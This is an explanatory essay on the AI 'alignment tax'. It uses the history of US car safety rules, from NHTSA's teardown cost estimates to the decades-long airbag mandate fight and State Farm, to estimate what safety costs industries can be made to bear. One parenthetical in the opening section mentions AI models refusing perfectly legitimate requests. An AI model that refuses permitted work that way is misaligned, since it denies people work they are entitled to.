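# How large safety costs regulated industries have been made to absorb, and what that suggests for AI

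## What is an alignment tax, and why look to older industries for its limit?

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. An alignment tax is any extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes from building an AI system to be safe, compared with the best system built without that aim. The word "tax" is a metaphor for the burden that a developer takes on by building the safe version and that a less careful rival avoids.

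Suppose a company can build a model for $100 million if it ignores safety altogether, or a safe model of equal ability for $115 million. The alignment tax is $15 million, or 15% of the cost of the unsafe model. If the safe model also takes 15 months to build instead of 12, the three-month delay is a second tax, and spending more may or may not eliminate it. If the safe model is worse at something customers care about, that loss is a third tax.

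Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, separated these three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* as development, time-to-deployment and performance taxes. He converts lost performance into money by counting the extra computing the safe model needs, each time someone uses it, to match the unsafe one. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one to match the unsafe model's single answer, the tax is 100%. Leike's admittedly rough guess was that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The training took about nine months the first time and about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. These figures are one insider's estimates for a much earlier generation of models.

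The tax can in principle take almost any value. The entry *alignment tax* on the forum LessWrong describes two extremes, "No Tax" and "Max Tax". Under the second, a developer either deploys an unaligned system or gets no benefit from AI at all. The entry's writers expect reality to fall somewhere between. It can even fall below zero. Most of OpenAI's customers, Leike reports, preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, and human evaluators on average preferred a small InstructGPT to a raw GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. (He adds that this leaves out content restrictions, such as refusals of perfectly legitimate requests, which may carry a tax of their own.)

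The idea of an alignment tax predates the term. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computers in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. One hurries where it can but takes enough care to have a better than 25% chance of success, and the other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. A one-year project would therefore take at least eighteen months, and a ten-year project at least twelve years. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea.

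### Reduce the tax, or get it paid

Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax, summarised in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*. Researchers can reduce it, either by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing those that are already easier to align. Or somebody can get it paid, by persuading individual developers or by arranging coordination, which is any arrangement (such as a law, treaty, industry agreement or norm) that makes competitors bear a cost together. The Alignment Newsletter's summary, posted under Christiano's *AI alignment landscape*, describes one part of AI policy work as improving our ability to pay the tax.

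Christiano himself would rather not rely on the second response. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* he asks that safe systems be "competitive", meaning about as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. More exactly, the fraction of resources that goes to alignment should shrink towards zero as systems grow more powerful.

One of Christiano's reasons is that researchers who settle for "probably affordable" are likely to fool themselves, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a method could be competitive but very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive one will be. His other reason is that no developer can use an expensive method alone, since whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will, by default, build the most efficient systems. Regulation could change that, but he calls domestic enforcement "a huge headache" already and expects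 international enforcement to be worse, because a less prudent country may overtake one that holds back its own AI industry. He grants that society will accept some cost, but argues that every increase makes coordination harder.

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, particularly where customers can easily switch suppliers. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption than either. He acknowledges that this is weak evidence, since the products differed in other ways too. He also points out that a company with no rivals would still have reason to avoid the tax, because a weaker product is worth less to customers and each day of delay means lost sales. An agreement among rivals removes the fear of losing ground to one another, but it doesn't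 remove this second incentive.

Others are more willing to accept a safe design that is less competitive. The interviewers' summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019) contrasts his insistence on competitiveness with MIRI's greater willingness to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. Anyone who builds only a narrow AI needs some way to restrain the people building broader systems, so it matters a great deal to them how large a tax coordination can sustain.

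Calls for AI developers to bear the alignment tax have lately come from inside the industry as well. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. The burden would mostly be lost time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that developers who coordinated could take that time without giving up commercial advantage. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step of his plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The second step requires agreement across the industry, and the third requires agreement among governments. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial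 chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. This is a company's account of itself, but it suggests that some developers will bear a little of the tax voluntarily.

The disagreement depends in large part on how large a safety cost coordination can sustain before somebody defects or the whole arrangement collapses. Nobody can learn this from AI yet, because binding rules there are new. Christiano told AI Impacts that watching how institutions solve problems analogous to AI safety was one of the things that could change his mind. Older industries are the obvious place to look for such cases.

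### The argument from precedent

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that the best analogy for AI is to cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to the economy and can kill large numbers of people if designed or operated badly. He wants AI rules modelled on those of agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees American air safety. The rules would require testing and let the government block a model's release.

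Yudkowsky had also cited older technologies, but to show what safety costs. He pointed to NASA, which on some projects wrote almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line, and to hospital equipment, rockets and nuclear plants. He offers these examples from general knowledge, without measurements, and they are much less informative about what costs competitors will accept. A space agency can pay 100 times as much for its code because no cheaper space agency is likely to take its customers. Cases in which a rule made all competitors bear the cost are more useful here.

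Spelled out, the argument from such cases runs like this:

1. Governments made other industries bear safety costs of size X, which the firms would not all have borne unasked, and those industries carried on.
2. Governments managed this under certain conditions, Y. (Perhaps the rule reached every competitor, say, and inspectors could tell who was complying.)
3. AI development meets conditions Y, or governments and developers could bring it to meet them.
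4. So coordination could make AI developers bear a cost of about X.

This is an argument by analogy, and it can fail at any step. The first premise depends on measurement, which is harder than it looks. The second is even harder to test, because each industry had many conditions in place at once and nobody can remove them one at a time to see which ones mattered. Amodei hedges on something like the third premise. He thinks the comparison with cars and airplanes suits the current stage of AI, but that the most powerful systems may come to look more like weaponizable nuclear material, in which case milder rules would no longer be enough.

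Even if all three premises hold, "about X" is only a rough estimate of the limit. The true limit might be higher, because the largest burden an industry has absorbed so far may not be the largest it could absorb. It might also be lower if the list of precedents includes only industries that survived their rules and leaves out cases where a similar burden proved too much.

### Measuring a safety cost

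X also needs a unit, and the older industries offer at least four. For a mass-produced product such as a car, the natural measure is safety's share of the price. For something built one at a time, such as a reactor, the measure is usually a multiple of project cost, where "one and a half times the cost" means a 50% tax. A third measure is the time lost between having a product and being allowed to sell it, which matters greatly for drugs. The fourth is the number of products that nobody started making because of the rule.

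An alignment tax can look large or small depending on what it is compared with. The $15 million in the example above is 15% of the project's cost. If customers pay $250 million for the model over its lifetime, and the company recovers the full $15 million from them, the tax is only 6% of the price. Economists call the share of a cost that a firm recovers from its customers its pass-through.

Leike gives a more extreme example, in which AI systems do the alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before any tax, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to only 11%. A tax is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of, and it is also easy to miscalculate. Leike writes that running four attempts on a tenth of all tasks amounts to a 40% tax, but one of those four attempts would have happened anyway, so the extra computing is 30% by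 his own definition.

An approach that scores well on one measure may score badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes date, cost and performance. Its example is training advanced AI systems to have human values, which it rates as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but slow to get working. Records of what carmakers added to their prices would help little in judging whether AI developers could tolerate such a delay. Lost performance is even harder to assess, because none of the four measures captures it directly.

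For price and project cost, and for time too if one counts months instead of dollars, the arithmetic is the same:

(cost with the rule − cost without the rule) ÷ cost without the rule

The hard part is estimating the cost without the rule. Suppose a law now requires the safeguards in the $115 million model, but the company would have spent $5 million on safety anyway, because customers dislike a chatbot that insults them. The cost without the rule is then $105 million, and the law has added $10 million, or about 9.5%. That $10 million is the attributable cost, the part of safety spending that happened because of the rule. The alignment tax is still 15%, because it is measured against a system built with no thought of safety. But 15% overstates what coordination achieved, because it includes the $5 million the company would have spent without the law.

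In practice, nobody can observe the $105 million. Once a rule binds every firm, the product without the safeguard disappears from the market, and analysts have to estimate what it would have cost. They can compare prices before and after the rule, but wages and technology change over the same years. They can compare two countries, but the countries differ in other ways too. Engineers can price each safety device separately, which gives a decent estimate of hardware costs but doesn't show how many firms would have installed the devices anyway, for reasons such as lawsuits and reputation. Some firms also act early when they expect a rule, so part of its cost appears in their accounts before the rule exists.

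In AI, it is already hard to separate spending on safety from spending on a better product. OpenAI's spending on InstructGPT made the model better behaved, but it also made it the version most customers wanted, so possibly very little of Leike's 5% to 20% was the cost of safety. Yudkowsky raises a related difficulty when he separates the "real premium on safety" for hospital equipment from the bureaucratic one. A firm's compliance cost, meaning everything it spends to meet a safety rule, includes both useful tests and useless paperwork.

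Whether firms can bear the cost of a safety measure is a separate question from whether the measure is worth the money. To answer the second question, regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they assign to small reductions in many people's risk of death, expressed per death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

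The formula fails for products that are never made. If the rules push the cost of the safe model from $115 million to $400 million and the company drops the project, it spends nothing on compliance. Anyone who added up compliance spending across the industry would conclude that this harsh rule had cost nothing, even though it kept customers from getting the model. An industry absorbs a cost when it pays and keeps building. If it stops building, the rule may have stayed in force and the public may even be safer, but the case is no evidence that anyone can sustain a tax of that size. Both can happen in the same industry, as when the owners of existing plants pay for the required changes and keep running them while nobody orders a new one.

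## How much have federal safety standards added to the price of a car?

Carmakers paid to meet safety rules and kept building cars. Their costs are unusually well documented because the American regulator has been taking cars apart since the late 1970s to find out how much its rules add to the cost of a car.

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the federal government power to set minimum safety standards for new vehicles. The first took effect in January 1968. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now writes the standards. Most of them set a level of performance, such as how well a car's side must withstand an impact, and leave the design to the manufacturer.

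Carmakers certify that their own cars meet every standard, and they don't need official approval before putting a new model on sale. NHTSA checks afterwards by buying cars and testing them. If a car fails, or a dangerous defect turns up later, the agency can order a recall, and since 1974 the maker has had to fix the fault free of charge. This system delays carmakers very little, since a finished car doesn't have to wait for a regulator's approval, but it means an unsafe car can reach the road before anyone outside the company has tested it.

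### Taking cars apart

NHTSA's contractors choose models that sell in large numbers, preferably the same model from before and after a standard took effect. They take the relevant system apart, weigh each part, work out how it was made, and estimate the cost of materials, labour and tooling. NHTSA then multiplies the total by 1.51 to cover the maker's fixed costs and the dealer's markup, so a part that costs $100 to make adds $151 to the estimated price of the car. The method therefore assumes that carmakers pass the full cost on to buyers. If competition forced carmakers to absorb some of it, buyers paid less than these estimates suggest.

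Simons (2024), in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, combined these studies into one estimate for every model year from 1968 to 2019. James Simons used to direct NHTSA's office of regulatory analysis, so this is the regulator's own account. He found that safety equipment connected with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) added $2,428 and 239 lb to the average 2019 car, or 9.2% of its price and 7.2% of its weight. For light trucks, which include SUVs, pickups and vans, the figures were $2,269 and 207 lb, or 5.9% of the price and 4.8% of the weight.

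These totals include the cost of some equipment that carmakers were not forced to add. Simons separates the voluntary cost from the cost attributable to each standard by how many new cars already had the equipment when NHTSA first formally proposed the standard. If 30% of new cars had a device in the last model year before the proposal and all of them have it two years later, he counts 30% of the cost as voluntary and 70% as attributable to the standard. He keeps the voluntary share at 30% in every later year.

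On that basis, the law accounted for $1,604 of the $2,428 in safety costs on a 2019 car, and manufacturers added the other $824 voluntarily. For light trucks, $1,368 was attributable to the law and $901 was voluntary. The attributable cost was about 6.1% of the average car's price of $26,385 and about 3.6% of the average light truck's $38,207. As a share of what the vehicle would have cost without the mandated equipment, which is the better basis for comparison with a tax, it was about 6.5% for cars and 3.7% for light trucks.

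The split between voluntary and required costs could be wrong in either direction. Antilock brakes are the most expensive single item, at $402, and Simons estimates that roughly three-quarters of new cars already had them when NHTSA proposed the standard that made them necessary. They would probably have spread further without any rule, so freezing the voluntary share at that level makes the law look more expensive than it was. But if a carmaker saw a rule coming and acted before the formal proposal, its spending counts as voluntary, which makes the law look less expensive. Simons acknowledges that nobody can be sure of carmakers' motives, and says he chose the proposal date to avoid guessing at them case by case.

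He also assigns no cost to anything that every vehicle already had in 1965, such as a horn or basic brakes, or to changes to the car's frame for frontal crash tests, because engineers redesign frames constantly and for many reasons. He excludes repairs, replacements and the labour of redesigning a dashboard if no new part results. The 9.2% therefore covers only part of the cost of making a car safe.

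### Fifty years of small increases

The cost took half a century to reach this level. The table gives Simons's estimates per average new vehicle, all in 2019 dollars.

| Model year | Cars: voluntary | Cars: attributable | Cars: total | Light trucks: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $258 | $94 | $352 | $207 |
| 1976 | $280 | $327 | $607 | $327 |
| 1985 | $250 | $301 | $552 | $399 |
| 1992 | $492 | $620 | $1,112 | $1,029 |
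| 2000 | $705 | $927 | $1,632 | $1,494 |
| 2008 | $834 | $1,242 | $2,076 | $2,034 |
| 2019 | $823 | $1,604 | $2,428 | $2,269 |

The total fell between 1976 and 1985 because there were no major new standards and carmakers got better at making the equipment that earlier standards required. Simons had repeated measurements for only a few devices, so much of this decline is estimated from a conventional learning curve that he applied to the rest. The total then rose through the 1990s with antilock brakes and airbags, and again after 2006 with tyre-pressure monitors, side airbags and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid.

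For a precedent, the size of each yearly increase matters as much as the total. The largest one-year rise in attributable cost was about $185, in model year 2008, which is well under 1% of the price of a car. NHTSA also often phases a standard in, so that a maker might have to equip 25% of its cars in the first year and 50% in the second, and can fit the change into its normal redesign schedule. The record shows that carmakers could bear an added cost of about 6% that built up over five decades, but it doesn't show whether they could have borne it all at once.

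### Was it worth the money?

Safety equipment also makes a car heavier, so it burns more fuel. This is a mild capability penalty, meaning a loss in what the product can do rather than a rise in what it costs to build. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) adds the cost of the extra fuel to the cost of the equipment. For all cars and light trucks from 1968 to 2019, the total was $1.05 trillion, of which $586 billion (56%) was attributable to the standards.

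The estimated benefits, by comparison, are $17.3 trillion, or $3.7 trillion if only economic losses count. The smaller figure covers losses such as medical care, missed work, property damage, legal costs and traffic jams. The larger one adds what people would pay to avoid pain, disability and early death, so the difference of more than $13 trillion is the value placed on life and health themselves. Few people would consider a retired person's death in a crash a small loss, even though it may cost the economy rather little.

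Either way, the benefits exceed the costs by a wide margin, though the standards alone did not produce all of those benefits. Far more people wear seat belts now than in 1968, and the cost figures leave out most of the spending on publicity campaigns that helped to persuade them.

The economist Sam Peltzman raised a more basic objection in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies at the time implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the mandated devices. Peltzman argued that these studies ignored the safety that buyers would have demanded anyway, and that they also ignored how drivers respond to a safer car, since people who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to slow down. He concluded that these effects almost completely offset the gain. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved the lives of people inside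 cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

Later evidence is mixed, but mostly less pessimistic. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American seat-belt laws and found that belt use reduced deaths, though by less than NHTSA assumed, with no significant sign that belted drivers became more careless. Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering (2006) followed drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. This is closer to Peltzman's view, and suggests that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. The response may depend on the device, since drivers can feel better brakes but are unlikely to notice a stronger door.

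Simons and colleagues credit the attributable equipment with $10.9 trillion of benefits. On their figures, riskier driving would have to cancel about 95% of that gain before the standards stopped being worth their cost. If only economic losses count, the threshold is about 74%. Peltzman's original claim that riskier driving offsets virtually all of the gain would exceed both thresholds, but a partial offset of the kind most people find plausible probably would not reach either. Carmakers bore the cost whether or not the equipment saved anyone.

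### Can regulators still add to the bill?

The latest large addition is automatic emergency braking, in which sensors detect an imminent crash and the car brakes if the driver hasn't. It began as a voluntary commitment in 2016, when twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, to fit it to nearly all their vehicles. They met the last of their targets in 2026, as IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports. But the requirements were modest, since a system could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph.

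Congress ordered a binding standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in 2024. From September 2029, new cars and light trucks would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and avoid pedestrians in tests by day and in the dark. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the pledge was not enough because most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above those it covers. The agency also publishes safety ratings to steer buyers towards better cars, but only about 70% of vehicles had stability control and rear-view cameras when those features were part of the ratings scheme.

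NHTSA expects the rule to cost $354 million a year in 2020 dollars, with $282 million going to better software and $72 million to a second radar on the 5% of vehicles that need one. Americans buy roughly 15 million new cars and light trucks a year, so this is about $24 per vehicle, or less than a tenth of 1% of the price. The agency expects the rule to save at least 362 lives a year. It puts the cost at no more than $680,000 per life saved (counting injuries as fractions of a life), well below the $11.6 million it uses as the value of a statistical life.

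The estimate is so low because it covers only improvements to what carmakers already install. About 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had some form of automatic braking. Under Simons's method, most of the basic system would count as voluntary, and only the improvements and the systems added to the remaining vehicles would count as due to the law.

Carmakers still fought the rule, and their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the association says that it supports automatic braking, on which the industry has spent more than a billion dollars, but that the rule will make vehicles more expensive. Its main objection is that avoiding all contact at such speeds is "practically impossible with available technology". It notes that only one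 of the vehicles NHTSA tested met the stopping requirements, and asks for something closer to the European standard, which accepts a less severe collision in some cases. NHTSA had been more optimistic because many 2019 and 2020 models in its tests repeatedly avoided a collision at speeds above those in its older test procedures.

If the carmakers are right, the $354 million covers a software upgrade that won't be enough, and nobody knows what an adequate one would cost. The government has since moved some way towards their view. At its request, the court put the case on hold in February 2025, and *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that it was still on hold in April 2026. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that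 2025 models still struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. Despite that title, the extension is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a new one. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls it "an unnecessary delay".

Carmakers already put about $1,600 of mandated equipment on each car, and they have spent more than two years resisting a standard that would add about $24. The dispute is mainly about whether they can meet the standard at all, so it is poor evidence that they have reached the limit of what they can afford. It better illustrates how slowly new requirements take effect. If NHTSA adopts the later deadline, full compliance will come almost ten years after Congress ordered the standard. Other rules have fared worse. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation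 Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), which draws on a Congressional Research Service report, says that Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015, and that NHTSA had finished six of them by 2022, all late.

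## Why did it take two decades to require airbags?

Automatic emergency braking took ten years to require, but airbags took more than twice as long. The government first proposed a rule in 1969, Congress required airbags by statute in 1991, and the requirement did not cover every new car until September 1997. Roughly halfway through that period, Justice Byron White (1983) wrote in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* that the government had imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed and again rescinded the requirement in about 60 official notices.

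The fight was over Standard 208, the federal standard for protecting people inside a car during a crash. Its first version, issued in 1967, required only seat belts. By the time it took effect, Simons notes, 34 states already required lap belts in the front seats, so carmakers had to change little. But most people left the belts unfastened.

Regulators therefore turned to passive restraints, which protect a car's occupants without any action on their part. The two kinds were airbags, which inflate when a sensor detects a sharp deceleration, and automatic belts, which are fixed to the door and move into place around the occupant when the door closes. At first only airbags were ready, so requiring passive restraints in practice meant requiring airbags.

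### Ford goes to the White House

The schedule in force in early 1971 required cars built after 15 August 1973 to protect people in a 30 mph head-on crash whether or not they wore seat belts. On 27 April 1971 Henry Ford II, the chairman of Ford, and Lee Iacocca, its president, met Richard Nixon in the Oval Office to complain. Nixon taped the conversation, and archivists later transcribed it under a court order in a lawsuit against General Motors, according to the Nixon Library's *automobile safety and air bag transcript*.

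In the transcript that the television programme Frontline published with *rollover*, Iacocca says that each Ford car already carried $150 of safety equipment and that the rules up to and including the airbag would add another $250. He complains that the regulators were promising to finish the job for $50. Ford adds that the Pinto, then $1,919, could cost about 50% more within three years, mostly because of federal requirements. A rule that applies to every competitor can still cost some of them more than others. Ford grants that foreign carmakers would have to meet the same rules, but says they paid half the wages.

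Three days later Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman called the Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, to say that the president wanted the order suspended. Volpe thought the decision was a mistake and predicted "an avalanche" of protest in the newspapers, but he complied. According to the documents in Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002), Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon had a further motive: he wanted an aide to ask Ford's people for a political contribution.

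The industry was less united than the meeting suggests. A White House memo from the same week reports that General Motors and Chrysler had objections to the passive restraint rule but accepted it, while Ford and American Motors "objected strenuously". By September Volpe had a gentler version that gave carmakers until the 1976 models. Executives privately told the White House that this was entirely acceptable, but that "for political purposes" they would announce that they had wanted a later date. Public complaints are evidently a poor guide to how much an industry can bear.

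### The car that wouldn't start

Until the new deadline, carmakers could take the simpler option of fitting lap and shoulder belts with an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Most chose this option for their 1974 models.

The seat belt interlock requirement took effect on 1 September 1973, and drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or a buzzer that kept sounding, and from letting carmakers use either one to meet a standard. NHTSA deleted the interlock requirement on 29 October 1974. Congress also gave itself a veto over any future standard that carmakers could meet with something other than belts.

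Money seems to have had little to do with this. (Simons never obtained a cost estimate for the interlock.) The interlock made the car only slightly less capable, but drivers had to deal with it every time they turned the key. An airbag costs far more but doesn't affect anyone until there is a crash.

The repeal also left a flaw in Standard 208. In April 1974, at a carmaker's suggestion, NHTSA had allowed automatic belts to have an ordinary release latch, provided an interlock and a buzzer encouraged people to reattach them. When Congress banned both safeguards, the agency removed them from the standard but still allowed the latch. Carmakers could now meet the passive restraint rule with a belt that its owner could unhook once and never use again.

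### Mandated, then rescinded

Courts and officials kept delaying the requirement. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the idea of requiring passive restraints but found that part of the test procedure was not objective enough, so the requirement was not technically in force. In 1976 a new Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, suspended it indefinitely. He found passive restraints technically and economically feasible, but he expected the public to resist them, and he proposed trying them first in up to 500,000 cars.

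His successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary. Within months of taking office in 1977, he issued a new mandate, starting with large cars in model year 1982 and reaching all cars by 1984. It was challenged in court in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*. One set of petitioners argued that Adams had too little evidence and had ignored the public's reaction and the hazards of the devices. Another argued that he was moving too slowly. The court upheld the rule. Congress also let it stand, although in 1979 the House voted overwhelmingly to stop NHTSA from spending money on any such standard unless buyers could choose ordinary belts instead.

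The Reagan administration took office in January 1981, when carmakers were in financial trouble, and by October NHTSA had rescinded the mandate. The agency had not changed its mind about airbags, but it no longer expected carmakers to install many of them. In 1977 it had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags and 40% automatic belts. By 1981 it was clear that carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and that most of those belts would be detachable. If people detached them, the country would spend about $1 billion for very little safety. NHTSA also feared that such a rule would turn the public against safety regulation in general.

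The limited evidence on whether people would detach automatic belts did little to support NHTSA's case. Among owners of Volkswagen Rabbits, 34% of those with manual belts wore them, compared with 84% of those with automatic belts. NHTSA discounted this because the Rabbits' automatic belts came with an interlock. But General Motors had sold 13,000 Chevettes in 1980 with automatic belts and no interlock, and 70% of their owners wore the belts, compared with 31% of Chevette owners with manual belts. The agency's stronger objection was that these buyers were not typical, since they had chosen cars with automatic belts.

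### What State Farm decided

The insurer State Farm and a trade association of insurers sued. Insurers pay when people get hurt, so they had the motive and the money to defend a safety rule that the government had abandoned.

Carmakers argued that courts should be as reluctant to interfere when an agency revokes a rule as when it never makes one. Justice White, writing for the Supreme Court, disagreed. The 1966 Act lets people challenge an order "revoking" a standard on the same terms as an order establishing one, and a court may set aside either if it is "arbitrary and capricious". An agency that revokes a rule also reverses its earlier judgment about how best to do what Congress asked, so it owes a reasoned explanation for the change, and a fuller one than it might owe for declining to act.

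To pass this test, the agency only has to look at the relevant evidence and give a reason that connects it to the decision. Judges may not substitute their own idea of good policy for the agency's.

NHTSA failed anyway. The standard let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, and the agency had concluded that detachable automatic belts would not work. Even if that was true, the obvious response was to stop accepting detachable belts and require airbags, not to drop the whole requirement, because NHTSA still believed that airbags saved lives. At the very least, the agency had to consider an airbag-only rule and explain why it rejected one, but its statement contained "not one sentence" on the subject.

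In court, the rule's opponents offered reasons against airbags, such as difficulties with small cars and a hostile public. White did not consider whether these reasons were good, because NHTSA hadn't given them at the time and a court can uphold an agency only on the grounds the agency itself relied on. He added that regulators need not discuss every possible policy, but they had to discuss airbags because these were already one of the two main ways to meet the existing standard.

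All nine justices agreed about airbags, but they split five to four over detachable belts. White thought NHTSA had overlooked people's inertia, since a manual belt doesn't protect someone who forgets to fasten it, while an automatic belt keeps working until someone deliberately undoes it. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four in the minority, found the agency's explanation adequate. He observed that its new view seemed to result from the election of a president from another party, and called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reassessing costs and benefits.

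State Farm made a mandate harder to repeal, but it did much less to prevent delay. The Court sent the question back to NHTSA rather than ordering anyone to install airbags. The agency could still have rescinded the rule with a better explanation, and the Court said it had been entitled to suspend the rule in the meantime. Under the 1977 mandate, the first large cars should have had passive restraints in the autumn of 1981. Although the insurers won, the first deadline slipped to September 1986.

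White also refused to draw any conclusion from the various votes in Congress. Even clear approval of the standard would not have limited NHTSA's freedom to reconsider it unless Congress had written the requirement into a statute. Congress, unlike an agency, has no duty to explain its decisions, so nobody could have saved the interlock with an argument like State Farm's.

### Belts or bags

In July 1984 NHTSA tried again, with a requirement that phased in between September 1986 and September 1989. Carmakers could still choose between belts and airbags. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable seat-belt laws by April 1989. This gave carmakers a reason to campaign for belt laws, and they did so alongside NHTSA. The insurers' victory had not ended the litigation. A Justice Department brief shows that in December 1986 opponents were asking the Supreme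 Court to review the new rule.

Most states passed belt laws, but too few of them met the terms of the clause, so the phase-in went ahead. The laws may have mattered as much as the airbags. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) reports that 86% of people wore their belts by 2012, so the interlock's purpose was largely achieved without it.

At first carmakers mostly chose automatic belts, as NHTSA had expected in 1981, and 41% of 1991 cars had them. These belts turned out to be expensive and unpopular. NHTSA's contractors, who examined only a few models, estimated that the most common types cost $208 to $230 a seat in 2019 dollars, compared with about $44 for an ordinary belt. Many people unhooked the door-mounted kind and used it like a manual belt.

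Airbags, meanwhile, spread very quickly. Simons finds a driver's airbag in 3% of 1989 cars, 26% of 1990 cars, 51% of 1992 cars and nearly all 1995 cars. Iacocca, by then running Chrysler, put one in every 1990 car the company built in the United States. Ralph Nader, in *Airbags and Nixon*, quotes him at an award ceremony saying that airbags had in some cases "flat out saved people's lives". (Nader had campaigned for car safety since the 1960s and plainly enjoyed reporting this.)

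In December 1991 Congress passed a statute that took the choice away from both NHTSA and the carmakers. It required airbags in all 1998 cars, and in vans and light trucks a year later. By model year 1996, nearly every new car already had a driver's airbag, and 93% also had one for the front passenger.

Buyers' tastes had changed to a large extent, but that does not fully explain the shift to airbags. In 1971 Iacocca told Nixon that Ford received thousands of letters about repairs and none about safety. Two decades later his company was choosing airbags when belts would have satisfied the law. But carmakers made that choice under a rule that required them to install one or the other. NHTSA had also favoured airbags by letting a car that had one for the driver keep an ordinary belt on the passenger's side until 1993. Before the phase-in began, only about one 1985 car in a thousand had an airbag.

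Simons attributes the whole cost of airbags to the law. As with antilock brakes, this probably overstates the law's cost in later years, since by the 1990s many buyers would have paid for airbags anyway.

### Who was right about the price?

Prices across the economy rose roughly fivefold between 1971 and 2019, and adjusting for that rise lets us compare the forecasts with the costs NHTSA's contractors later found when they took airbags apart. All the figures are for a whole car.

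| Estimate | 1971 dollars | 2019 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' promise, as Iacocca reported it | $50 | about $250 |
| Transportation Department forecast, 1973 cars | $100 | about $500 |
| Transportation Department forecast, 1975 cars | $150–200 | about $750–1,000 |
| Iacocca's forecast, airbags and other new safety equipment | $250 | about $1,250 |
| Measured, two airbags, 1992–96 cars | | $550 |
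| Measured, two airbags, 2007 cars | | $389 |
| Estimated, two airbags, 2019 cars | | $365 |

The department came closest to what airbags cost in the 1990s, and Iacocca's figure was more than twice that cost. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because his $250 included other equipment and carmakers had another twenty years to improve the design. The driver's airbag alone cost $529 in the few cars that had one between 1985 and 1987. A carmaker forced to install two airbags in 1973 might well have paid something like the department's higher forecast.

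The industry spent twenty years fighting the expense of airbags, which looked significant in 1971. The department's own cost forecasts amounted to between 5% and 10% of the price of a $1,919 Pinto. By 2019, a pair of airbags accounted for about 1.4% of the price of an average car.

The delay also had causes other than cost. Coleman suspended the rule after finding it affordable, and NHTSA rescinded it in 1981 because of a loophole that its own earlier decisions had created. Every new Secretary could reopen the question, and most did. NHTSA's *Regulatory Analyses, Regulatory Evaluations, and Other Reports* lists sixteen analyses of Standard 208 between April 1971 and July 1984, four of them in 1981 alone. Carmakers who disliked the rule rarely had to defeat it outright, because they could wait for the next review.

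### The people airbags killed

Opponents had also warned that airbags might be dangerous, and they turned out to be partly right. In 1971 carmakers told the White House that nobody yet had the technology to make safe ones, and the petitioners in *Pacific Legal Foundation* accused Adams of ignoring the hazards.

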